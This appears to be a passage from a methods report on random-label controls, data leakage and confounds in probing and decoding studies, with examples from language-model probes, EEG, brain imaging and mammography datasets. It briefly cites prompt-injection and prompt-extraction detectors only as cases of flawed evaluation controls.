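The prefix's low score on the random network does not show that it learns nothing on the trained one. The prefix works through GPT-2's own computations, so it may fail on a random network simply because those computations no longer do anything useful. On the trained network it learned 74.5% of the random tags, so it can memorise. Li, Cotterell and Sachan leave open why it does so badly on the random network.

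How easily a probe learns random tags also depends on which parts of the network are random. Random tags were easier to learn from Hewitt and Liang's untrained network than from either layer of ELMo, but harder to learn from Li, Cotterell and Sachan's random GPT-2 than from the trained one. A likely reason is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word representations and randomised only the step that combines them, while Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset all the parameters. Researchers who report a "random network" baseline should therefore say which parts they reset.

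Running all four combinations is more informative than using either null alone. For the probe with hidden layers, training GPT-2 raised accuracy by 46.1 points on the real tags and by 23.9 on the random tags. Training therefore made words much easier to recognise, which probably explains some of the improvement on the real tags. Subtracting one increase from the other would not give the share due to grammar, because a word's identity helps a probe predict that word's real part of speech much more than it helps with the part of speech of an unfamiliar word. But researchers who had tried only the real tags on both networks might have credited all 46.1 points to grammar.

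### Recent probes

Researchers still use control tasks on much larger language models, usually adapted to the data. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes to predict a model's answers to simple questions, such as what colour an object is, from the model's internal activity. Each probe's score was the share of test questions for which its top ten guesses included the right word. No object appeared in both the training and test data. For each probe, Nadaf trained another on shuffled answers and accepted a result only if the real probe scored at least five percentage points higher.

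On the colour question, the real probes scored between 82% and 88% on six language models, while the probes trained on shuffled answers scored between 88% and 99%, so Nadaf rejected all six results. There are only a few common colours, so a probe can list them all and be right about 88% of the time without using the object.

Memorised objects cannot explain these scores, because the test objects were new. The shuffled answers showed that the chance level was very high. Nadaf could also have found this by counting how many test objects had one of the ten most common colours in the training data, but the control works even if the researcher does not think to check.

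Other results passed easily. A probe for the first letter of a word scored 91.2% on one model, compared with 34.6% for shuffled answers. The weakest result to pass was for capital cities on another model, at 11.8%, which was 11 points above its control. The data contain only 90 countries, so the test set has about 18, and a score of 11.8% means about two correct answers. A single country changes the score by more than the five-point threshold, so this result could easily be luck.

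Mehrafarin and Konstas used the two controls described earlier to test whether their probes relied on a state's position in a model's reasoning. The table gives the average AUC over 25 tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

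The second row shows that the probes can partly tell where in the reasoning a state comes from. The third row shows that this helps little with labels that have the real success rate at each position. The random labels can switch from "success" to "failure" between neighbouring positions, whereas the real success rates differ less, so knowing the position helps less. The probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones on all 25 tasks for both models, though on one task for Qwen the difference was only 0.042 and the AUC on the real labels was 0.524.

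Position is therefore a poor explanation for most of these results. But different pieces of reasoning also share words, and a probe might learn that copying the model's state at a particular word tends to produce the right answer. Neither control tests this, because both break any link between the words and success. Giving each word a random label, as Hewitt and Liang did, would show how easily the probe could recognise words.

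In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) chose not to use control tasks. They trained linear probes on a language model's activity to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as the number of ps in "apple". They put each word in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a probe could not have memorised the count for a test word. They argue that the concern behind control tasks therefore does not arise.

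They are right that a standard control task would be pointless here. If each word had a random label, a probe could not learn anything from those labels that would help it predict the labels of new words, so the control would score at chance whatever the real probe had learned. They also didn't have Nadaf's problem with colours, because they sampled equal numbers of words for each count.

But a split by word can still put "apple" in the training data and "apples" in the test data. Both have the same number of ps, so if the network's internal activity is similar for the two words, a probe could copy the count from one to the other without detecting any letters. Datta and colleagues could test for this by giving each family of related words one random count and keeping their original split. If the probe predicted these counts above chance, they would need to put each family entirely in the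 training data or entirely in the test data.

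## Finding the cause of an above-chance result

When a pipeline predicts meaningless classes above chance, researchers can look for the cause by changing one thing, rerunning the null-label task, and restoring the original pipeline before trying the next change. If they draw new labels and change the data split together, either change could explain a fall to chance.

In an invented study, twenty people listen to 48 sounds, half made by animals and half by tools, while electrodes record their EEG. Each sound plays five times in a row in each half of the session, and the sounds come in a new random order in each half. Each listener therefore provides 480 responses from 96 short stretches of recording. The researchers use everyone's labels to choose the best of three frequency bands, then cross-validate a classifier for each listener, splitting the responses at random.

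In this invented study, they test the pipeline by giving each sound one of two null labels, with 12 animals and 12 tools in each null class. Accuracy should be 50%, but it is 66%. The table shows what happens when they make each change separately.

| Single change | What a fall to chance would point to | Null accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw 20 new sets of null labels | The first labels matched a real property by accident | 65% |
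| 2. Hold out whole sounds | The classifier recognises sounds, or something unique to each sound | 50% |
| 3a. Label every response separately | The fault requires related responses to share a label | 50% |
| 3b. Label every stretch, with opposite labels for a sound's two stretches | The classifier recognises sounds | 66% |
| 4. Choose the frequency band inside each training fold | The test labels influenced the choice | 66% |
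| 5. Replace the recordings with random numbers | The fault depends on patterns in the recordings | 50% |

### Reading the results

Replacing the labels is the easiest change to make, and it tests the labels rather than the pipeline. Accuracy barely changes here, so an accidental match between the first set of labels and the data is not the cause.

Holding out whole sounds brings accuracy down to chance, but this doesn't show whether the classifier was recognising sounds or moments in the session. Each stretch contains only one sound, so holding out a sound also holds out both of its stretches.

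A grouped split also has to hold out the right groups. *bioLeak* reports simulations with no real signal in which the outcome was linked to the batch a sample came from. A permutation test detected above-chance performance in 98% of the data sets when the split kept each person's samples together, but in only 2% when it kept each batch together. A researcher who had tried only the split by person would have ruled out leakage between samples from the same person but would not have identified batch as the cause.

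In the listening study, the researchers find the cause by changing which responses share a label. When each response is labelled separately, accuracy is at chance, so the test labels are not leaking directly. The researchers then give the two stretches of each sound opposite labels. Recognising a sound no longer helps, because its responses are split evenly between the two labels. Accuracy stays at 66%, so the classifier must be recognising stretches of time.

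Kinahan, Saidi and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Achieving Reproducibility in EEG-Based Machine Learning* (2024), using 45 real EEG samples from one person who imagined moving their hands or feet. Accuracy was 50% when each sample had its own random label and 88% when neighbouring samples shared a random label.

The fourth change rules out the choice of frequency band as the cause. If several steps in a pipeline use the labels, researchers should move them into the training folds one at a time, because their effects can differ greatly. Kinahan and colleagues found, using the real labels of the same 45 samples, that selecting features on all the data raised accuracy from 49% to 60%. Choosing combinations of electrodes on all the data raised it from 46% to 94%.

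The random numbers in the fifth change match the recordings in the number of responses and the number of measurements per response. Accuracy falls to 50%, so the code and the scoring cannot produce the result without the recordings. The researchers could then try random numbers that drift slowly. If accuracy rose again, drift alone could explain the 66%.

Some researchers may prefer to test the pipeline on pure noise first, because a fault that appears even there will probably distort every later test. Görgen and colleagues advise sorting tests by how much a failure in one would affect the others.

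### More than one fault

Testing one repair at a time can mislead if a pipeline has two faults that can each produce a high score alone. Removing either fault leaves the other in place, so the score stays high and both look harmless. Researchers can instead make all the repairs together, confirm that null accuracy is at chance, and then undo one repair at a time. Accuracy will rise whenever they restore a fault that can produce the result by itself.

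Measuring how much each fault contributes is harder. *bioLeak* compares four ways of predicting three-year survival from gene activity in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. The most careful version held out whole studies, selected 100 genes inside each training fold and had an AUC of 0.610. Using all 2,000 genes raised the AUC to 0.682, then splitting samples at random raised it to 0.717, and finally adding three features that leaked information raised it to 0.810. In this order, the leaking features account for 47% of the total increase, but according to the paper, a different order would give different shares.

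The first increase occurred because the classifier did better with all the genes than with 100, not because of leakage. This gain would not appear in a null run.

### The Same Analysis Approach

Görgen and colleagues propose a broader set of checks, the Same Analysis Approach, which can find some faults before an experiment begins. Researchers keep the real labels and the whole analysis, but replace the recordings with variables from the experimental design, control data such as reaction times, or simulated data with no effect.

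They illustrate it with the four-run experiment described at the start of this report, in which conditions A and B each come first in two runs and accuracy is 0%:

| Input to the classifier | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Condition, coded as A = 1 and B = 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Run number | 50% | 50% |
| Trial number within the run | 50% | 0% |
| Reaction time | 50% | 0% |
| Random numbers, averaged over many simulations | 50% | About 50% |

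The first row is a positive control, which confirms that the analysis can detect a difference between A and B. The trial number reveals the fault, and the reaction times suggest that trial order affected the participants. Testing with random numbers does not reveal the fault because they contain no effect of trial order, so a pipeline can pass that test and still fail on real recordings.

The same reversal happens with any even number of runs. Suppose there are 2m runs, half with A first, and the second trial in a run always measures d higher than the first. Suppose also that the test run is one in which A came first. In the remaining 2m − 1 runs, A came second m times and B came second m − 1 times. A's training average is therefore d/(2m − 1) higher than B's, but in the test run A is d lower than B.

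Without noise, accuracy is 0% however many runs there are. The difference between the training averages shrinks from a third of the order effect with four runs to a nineteenth with 20, so noise in real data hides more of it. Görgen and colleagues warn that accuracy can still be significantly below chance with many runs, because more runs also make the estimate more precise.

They use the same checks to compare two repairs. One repair chooses the order in each run at random. Accuracy then averages 50% over many experiments, but it is never 50% in a single four-run experiment. It is 0% for three-eighths of the possible sequences, 75% for half and 100% for the remaining eighth.

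The better repair keeps the balanced design but leaves out two runs at a time, one with each order. The order effect then cancels out in the training data, and accuracy is 50% in every experiment. In brain scans of 17 people who each completed six runs, leaving out one run gave accuracies significantly below chance, while training on two runs of each order removed the bias.

Researchers must also choose how to present a design variable to the classifier. In the invented listening study, a linear classifier could learn little from numbering the stretches 1 to 96, because their labels follow no order. Görgen and colleagues suggest representing a category as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place. With 96-item lists of this kind, the classifier would recognise almost every stretch and score close to 100% under the random split.

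### Averages of unequal numbers of trials

Görgen and colleagues' second example has a subtler fault. In each run, people pressed a left button 12 times and a right button three times. The analysis averaged the brain responses for each button and classified the averages. It seemed to find information about the button across much of the brain within two seconds of a press, although the blood response that the scanner measures takes about four seconds to appear.

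The analysis gave a significant result for 33% of 10,000 sets of random numbers, instead of the expected 5%. Averaging equal numbers of left and right presses reduced the rate to 5.4%.

The cause was that averages of three responses have twice the standard deviation of averages of 12. If single responses have a standard deviation of 1, averages of three have a standard deviation of 0.58 and averages of 12 have one of 0.29. Suppose a classifier puts its boundary 0.3 above the shared mean and labels everything below it "left". It correctly classifies 85% of the left-button averages and 30% of the right-button ones, or 58% overall. A classifier that puts its boundary midway between the two classes' training averages will usually misplace it in a direction that raises accuracy above chance, because the more variable class tends to have the training average further from the shared mean.

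A null-label control would detect this fault only if the researchers shuffled the individual presses and then averaged them again, 12 at a time for one class and three at a time for the other. Shuffling the finished averages would put both kinds of average in each class and hide the difference.

### Repairing the split

The right fix depends on what the researchers want to claim. If they want their listening-study classifier to work for new sounds, they need to hold out whole sounds, which also keeps those sounds' stretches out of the training data. If they care only about familiar sounds heard at new times, they can hold out whole stretches.

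Suppose they hold out eight sounds at a time, and accuracy on the real categories falls from 74% to 58%. Some of this drop may come from training on only 40 different sounds instead of 48. They can check by training on 20, 30 and 40 sounds and testing on sounds left out of training. If accuracy is still rising at 40, the classifier would probably do better with more sounds. Holding out fewer sounds at a time leaves more for training but requires more training runs.

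The estimate is also less certain than the number of responses suggests. Baygin and colleagues give an approximate formula for the effective number of independent examples:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of examples, m is the number per group and ρ is the correlation between examples in the same group. Suppose the classifier's successes and failures on responses to the same sound have a correlation of 0.2. One listener's 480 responses, ten per sound, then give about as much information as 171 independent ones. At 58% accuracy, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, instead of the 2.3 that the ordinary formula gives.

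Small test sets make it easy to choose a flattering split. Kinahan and colleagues trained classifiers on 100 random splits of their 45 samples, and accuracy ranged from 33% to 88%, with an average of 62%. Each test set had only nine samples, so one more correct answer raised accuracy by 11 percentage points. Researchers should choose the repaired split before seeing its scores.

Some datasets come without a list of groups. *Refnd* (2026) describes models that predict how strongly peptides, short chains of amino acids, act against microbes. Under a random split, 1,494 peptides in the test set had close relatives in the training data and only 231 did not. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.065 higher for a neural network than for a linear model. This gap shrank to 0.022 when a standard clustering program kept similar peptides on the same side of the split, and disappeared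 under a stricter split. A partial fix can therefore leave some of the inflation.

A repair can also introduce a new bias, so researchers should rerun the null labels after any repair. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte predicted people's gender from brain scans while trying to remove the influence of brain size. Dropping participants until brain size no longer differed between men and women made accuracy too high, because it tended to remove people who were hard to classify. Subtracting the effect of brain size from the whole data set made accuracy too low, sometimes significantly below chance. This negative bias disappeared when they estimated the effect separately in each training fold.

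### What to report

A reader needs the following details to judge a null-label control:

- what received each null label, such as a sound or a person, and how many of these units were in each class;
- how many sets of labels the researchers drew, how they balanced them, and the random seeds;
- the first step of the pipeline that used the null labels in place of the real ones;
- which groups the repaired split held out, and how many different groups remained for training;
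- the real and null scores under the repaired split, including the spread of the null scores.

One sentence can cover the first three. In their sample methods paragraph, Baygin and colleagues write that a control with 999 permutations repeated the complete pipeline after shuffling labels by subject. Kinahan and colleagues propose a standard summary sheet for EEG classifiers, with sections on preprocessing, tuning and reproducibility where these details would fit.

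It is also useful to report the scores from before the repair. For the invented listening study, they would be:

| Data split | Real categories | Null labels |
|---|---|---|
| Responses split at random | 74% | 66% |
| Whole sounds held out | 58% | 50% |

The second row is the result to rely on. The first row helps readers judge earlier studies that used the same kind of recordings and split the responses at random.

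## What a chance-level result leaves open

In the invented listening study, holding out whole sounds brought null accuracy down to 50%, while accuracy on the real categories stayed at 58%. If the animal sounds were louder on average, a classifier could still reach 58% by detecting the brain's response to loudness rather than how it distinguishes animals from tools. The null labels would not reveal this, because each null class contained 12 animals and 12 tools, and so a similar mixture of loud and quiet sounds.

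### Confounds that survive the control

Random labels are unrelated to both the property of interest and every confound. A model that relies entirely on a confound therefore scores at chance on null labels, just as a sound model does.

Mammograms (breast X-rays) provide an extreme example. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, tested six public mammography data sets with classifiers that saw only information that should be irrelevant to the diagnosis. For KAU-BCMD, a collection from King Abdulaziz University, one classifier received only each image's width, height, pixel count and proportions. It separated images radiologists had rated suspicious from those rated negative with an AUC of 1.0000, and with 0.979 on a public copy of the data. In each copy, the two classes had no image sizes in common. The researchers suspect that the two groups of images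 were exported or cropped separately.

A null-label control would miss the link between image size and label. Of the 1,991 images, 126 (6.3%) are in the suspicious class. If a researcher shuffled the ratings among patients, about 6.3% of the images of each size would be labelled suspicious on average, so size would no longer predict the label. A model that relied on size could score an AUC close to 1 on the real labels and 0.5 on the null ones without learning anything about cancer. Resizing the images doesn't solve the problem. After Toufah and colleagues made them all the same size, four simple measures of sharpness and contrast still gave an AUC of 0.847 on the public copy.

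Another data set, the Chinese Mammography Database, has two parts. About 51% of the cases in one part are malignant, compared with 98% in the other, so knowing which part a case came from gives an AUC of 0.775. Toufah and colleagues therefore kept only the more balanced part. It passed both planned checks, with an AUC of 0.500 for image size and 0.581 for sharpness and contrast, against a limit of 0.60. They then ran an unplanned check and found that the serial number in the patient's identifier predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.993, because the patients are listed in long runs with the same diagnosis.

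A model given only the images has no access to the serial number, so it could use the order only if the images changed along the list, for example because a hospital replaced its equipment partway through. Toufah and colleagues did not test for this, so their result is a warning about the data set but does not prove that models trained on it are wrong. They also have a commercial interest in such checks, since all three work for a company that develops mammography software and two are named on a related patent application.

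Confounds can also come from the participants. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* (Kessler, Enge and Skeide, 2025) analysed seven EEG experiments with 2,592 combinations of preprocessing steps. In one experiment, people searched for a target on the left or right of a screen, and a classifier predicted the side. Removing signals caused by eye movements lowered accuracy, probably because people had glanced towards the target. In another, the classifier predicted which hand pressed a button, and removing muscle activity lowered accuracy. Shuffling the labels would not reveal either problem, because each null class would contain a mix of left and right glances, or of left-hand and right-hand presses.

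### Controls that cannot fail

The Chinese data set was certain to pass the check on image size, because all its images measure 2294 by 1914 pixels. Some null-label controls are just as uninformative, because they score at chance whether or not the pipeline has the fault the researchers are worried about.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, evaluate a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text to take control of a language model. They use 12,111 examples from 16 public benchmarks and assign them to folds one by one, so near-identical prompts can end up in both the training and test data. They describe a random-label control that shuffles the labels and compares them with the detector's existing predictions, and they conclude from the chance-level result that the detector doesn't exploit leakage. But as in the *MegNIST* study, shuffling labels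 against fixed predictions cannot reveal leakage, because a detector that had memorised every test prompt would also score at chance.

The reported score, an F1 of 84.44%, does not fit this description. F1 combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If 73% of the prompts were attacks, a detector that flagged every prompt would get this score. The real detector had an F1 of about 98.6%, so in that case it must have flagged close to 73% of prompts. Comparing those predictions with shuffled labels should give an F1 of about 73%.

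Goehausen and Sousa may have retrained the detector on the shuffled labels, which their software also allows. A detector trained on random labels that are mostly "attack" would tend to flag everything. Even then, the control could not show whether the detector was recognizing near-identical prompts, because each prompt would have received its own shuffled label. Their separate check can show this by comparing the main results with those from folds that keep near-identical prompts together.

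Retraining does not help if the training data contains no information about the test items' null labels. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained linear probes to predict the answers to 191 multiple-choice questions from the internal activity of a model that processes images and text. As a control task, they assigned each question a fixed random letter from A to D. They cite Hewitt and Liang, whose control task worked because the same words recur in new sentences. In *Cosine Misleads*, each question appears only once, so remembering its letter does not help with any other question.

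The probe received 2,048 numbers per question and trained on about 153 questions at a time, so it could probably have memorised any set of letters, but it would still have scored at chance on the held-out questions. Zhang, Fang and Liang scaled the features inside each training fold and describe no earlier step that fits anything to the labels. Their control could therefore reveal little except a coding or scoring error.

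The random letters also gave them the wrong baseline, because each letter was equally likely and chance was therefore 25%. The correct answer was A for 71 of the 191 real questions and B for 70, so always answering A would score 37.2%. The weakest of their five models had a probe accuracy of 48.7% at the point where it produces its answer. That is nearly 24 points above 25%, but only 11.5 points above always answering A. Shuffling the real answers among the questions would have preserved this imbalance.

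In other studies, items recur across the training and test data, but the null labels don't depend on them. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions. Each example combines hidden instructions with either an ordinary question or one of 83 attack templates. In one test, both the instructions and the templates had appeared in the training data. Every example with a template is an attack, so a detector could do well just by recognising templates.

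The researchers shuffled the labels of individual examples and retrained the detector. After they flipped any AUC below 0.5, the values ranged from 0.500 to 0.531. They took this as evidence against memorisation and contamination of the evaluation. But examples with the same template had different null labels, so recognising the template could not raise the score.

Their other results show that such a control can miss a detector's dependence on familiar templates and instructions. One variant of the detector used only the probabilities of the input's last 20 tokens (words or parts of words). On one language model, its AUC was 0.983 when the templates and instructions were familiar but only 0.545 when both were new. Shuffling individual labels would have reduced this variant's AUC to chance too. A better control would give each template and each ordinary question one random label. The best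 evidence for the main detector is that its AUC stayed above 0.94 on new templates and instructions.

Before running a null-label control, researchers can work out what a pipeline with the suspected fault would score. If it would score at chance, they need to assign the labels differently.

### Low power and positive controls

A control that can detect a fault may still miss it by chance. Suppose a classifier is tested on two equal null classes, and it recognises some of the test items and guesses on the rest. The table shows how often a single null run would score significantly above chance at the 5% level, if the items are independent.

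| Share of test items recognised | Expected null accuracy | Detected with 100 test items | Detected with 1,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 11% | 46% |
| 10% | 55% | 24% | 93% |
| 20% | 60% | 62% | Over 99% |

Running the control with more sets of null labels makes small deviations from chance easier to detect. With 1,000 test items, the average accuracy across 20 independent runs has a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, so an average of 52.5% would be clearly above chance.

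The choice of classifier also affects what a control detects. In the 72-picture EEG data, DeepConvNet's accuracy on the arbitrary sets was not significantly above chance after correction for the number of tests. Yet Kilgallen and colleagues found that the repeated pictures had inflated the same network's accuracy on the real categories by 4.6 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 6.5). Someone who had run the control only with DeepConvNet might have concluded that repeated pictures were harmless.

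In *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias*, a study of particle collisions, Pan (2026) used a positive control. Pan trained a network to keep information about collision type in one part of its internal activity and information about the observing conditions in another. Pan then used a probe to predict which of five sets of conditions each example came from.

| Input and labels | Probe accuracy |
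|---|---|
| Second part of the network's activity, real labels | 24.7% |
| Same activity, shuffled labels | 20.0% |
| Activity with a code for the conditions added | 100% |

Chance is 20%. Without the last row, a score of 24.7% could mean either that the activity contained little information about the conditions or that the probe didn't work. The perfect score in that row rules out a broken probe. But the added code directly encoded the answer, so the test does not show that the probe could find a faint signal. A researcher could test this by adding weaker and weaker signals until the probe no longer detected them.

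A researcher can test whether a null-label control detects a fault by adding that fault deliberately. For example, they could replace 5% of the test items with exact copies of training items, keeping the copies' null labels, and rerun the control. If null accuracy does not rise, a chance-level score from the original pipeline is poor evidence that its test set contains no such copies.

### Why researchers should not subtract the null excess

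In the 72-picture data, accuracy on new pictures shows what happens when a researcher subtracts the null excess from the real accuracy.

| Classifier | Real categories, familiar pictures | After subtracting the null inflation | Real categories, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADCNN | 51.3% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepConvNet | 43.5% | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| LDA | 39.8% | 37.7% | 35.4% |

Here the null inflation is how much more accurately each classifier predicted the arbitrary sets for familiar pictures than for new ones. Subtracting it corrects too much for ADCNN and too little for the other two classifiers. The subtraction also ranks DeepConvNet above ADCNN, although ADCNN scored more than four points higher on new pictures.

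A simple model explains why the null inflation can be too large. Suppose a classifier recognises the picture in a share q of responses and otherwise has the accuracy a that it would have on new pictures. Recognition helps only when the classifier would have been wrong, so it raises accuracy by:

q × (1 − a)

If q is 12%, accuracy on twelve arbitrary sets, where a is only 1/12, rises by 11.0 points, as it did for ADCNN. On the real categories, where ADCNN's a is 43.3%, the same q would raise accuracy by 6.8 points, fairly close to the 7.9 that Kilgallen and colleagues measured.

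The same model does not fit LDA. A null inflation of 2.1 points implies that q is 2.3%, which would inflate the real accuracy by 1.5 points, but the actual inflation was 4.5. LDA probably learned more about individual pictures from the real categories than from the arbitrary sets, because a rule for faces can also pick up details of particular faces. The inflation therefore depends on the task as well as the classifier, so the inflation measured on a null task cannot be used to correct the accuracy on a real one.

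For the same reason, a probe's selectivity is not a corrected accuracy.

### Predicting the label from the confound

The most direct way to look for a confound is to try to predict the real label from it alone, as Toufah and colleagues did with image size. The test is quick, since reading the dimensions of all 10,229 image files in one of their data sets took about four minutes. The limit of 0.60 is a matter of judgement. Of their 24 results, 14 exceeded it, while 16 would have exceeded a limit of 0.55 and ten a limit of 0.70.

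A high score does not prove that a model uses the confound, and some variables predict a diagnosis for good reasons. In the more balanced part of the Chinese data set, age alone gave an AUC of 0.674. Toufah and colleagues do not count this as a fault, because age is associated with breast cancer in the patients themselves. But a model's score is evidence that it uses the image only if it is higher than 0.674.

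Researchers can check whether a model depends on a confound by testing it on data where the confound no longer predicts the label. Toufah and colleagues cite a study of hip fractures in which a model's accuracy fell to chance on a test set balanced for patient and hospital variables.

Shuffling labels within strata is another option. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* describes models that predict a numerical target from brain scans. For one data set, the researchers shuffled the targets only among people of the same gender, and for another only among people scanned at the same site. If the model then scores higher with the real targets than with the shuffled ones, that is evidence that the scans contain information about the target beyond gender or site.

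Shuffling labels among images of the same size would not work in KAU-BCMD, because each size contains only one class and the shuffle would change nothing. No analysis of these images alone can separate the effect of cancer from the effect of file preparation.

Researchers can also examine a model's predictions directly. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* does this with two permutation tests. The partial confounder test checks whether people with the same true sleep health get different predictions depending on a confound such as age. A small p-value suggests that the confound affects the predictions. The full confounder test starts by assuming that the confound entirely drives the predictions, so a small p-value is reassuring. Both tests work only for confounds that the researchers have thought of and measured.

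### Decoding before the stimulus

If pictures appear in an unpredictable order, a viewer's brain activity cannot indicate a picture's class before the picture appears. Researchers can therefore run the classifier on the signal recorded just before each picture. Accuracy above chance suggests a problem such as slow drift in a block design. They should run this check before baseline correction, which subtracts each trial's average pre-stimulus signal and so removes much of what the check could detect.

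Filtering can also cause above-chance accuracy before the stimulus, even if the experiment is sound. Researchers often use a high-pass filter to remove slow changes from EEG. Many of these filters calculate each value from both earlier and later parts of the recording, so a response to the stimulus can change the filtered values from before the stimulus.

For example, suppose a filter subtracts the average of the surrounding two seconds from the signal at each moment. A picture of a face causes a 10-microvolt response that starts when the picture appears and lasts half a second. A picture of a house causes a 6-microvolt response with the same timing, and the signal is otherwise zero. Half a second before the picture appears, the two-second window already includes the whole response, so its average is 2.5 microvolts for a face and 1.5 for a house. The filtered signal at that moment is −2.5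 for a face and −1.5 for a house, so a classifier can tell them apart before the picture appears.

The same effect can make a real response seem to begin too early, so filtered data are poor evidence of exactly when the brain distinguishes two classes. A null-label control that gives each trial a fresh label would not detect the problem, because both null classes would contain faces and houses.

Kessler and colleagues found that filtering out more of the slow signal consistently raised decoding accuracy. Some preprocessing combinations also gave significant decoding before the stimulus. Choosing the filter with the highest accuracy could therefore make the timing less trustworthy.

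One remedy is to repeat the analysis with a weaker filter. *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory* reports nearly identical results with the filter's cutoff lowered from 0.1 Hz to 0.01 Hz. *Parallel processing of face and house stimuli*, a study of when different visual areas respond, used no software filters.

Chance-level accuracy before the stimulus does not rule out confounds that arise afterwards. In the visual search experiment, for example, people could glance towards the target only once it had appeared.

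### New data from another source

Testing on data from another hospital, laboratory or benchmark can reveal confounds that nobody thought to check for. Goehausen and Sousa tested their detector on each of the 16 benchmarks in turn, after training it on the other 15. The detector did much worse than average on a benchmark built around role-playing.

A drop like this may occur because the detector relied on quirks of the familiar benchmarks, or because the new prompts are harder to classify. To investigate, researchers can train on part of the new source and test on the rest. If accuracy recovers, the new data contain enough information to predict the label, but the original model had not learned to use it.

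Fixing the analysis before looking at the new data also helps. Pan chose the models, settings and criteria for success before opening a further batch of simulated collisions, which prevented any tuning to that batch. But the batch came from the same public collection as the earlier ones, so a confound in how that collection was made could have affected all of them.

The new data need to differ from the old in how the confound relates to the label. Mammograms from a hospital that exports every image the same way, whatever the diagnosis, would make a better test than a second copy of KAU-BCMD, because image size predicts the rating in both copies that Toufah and colleagues examined.
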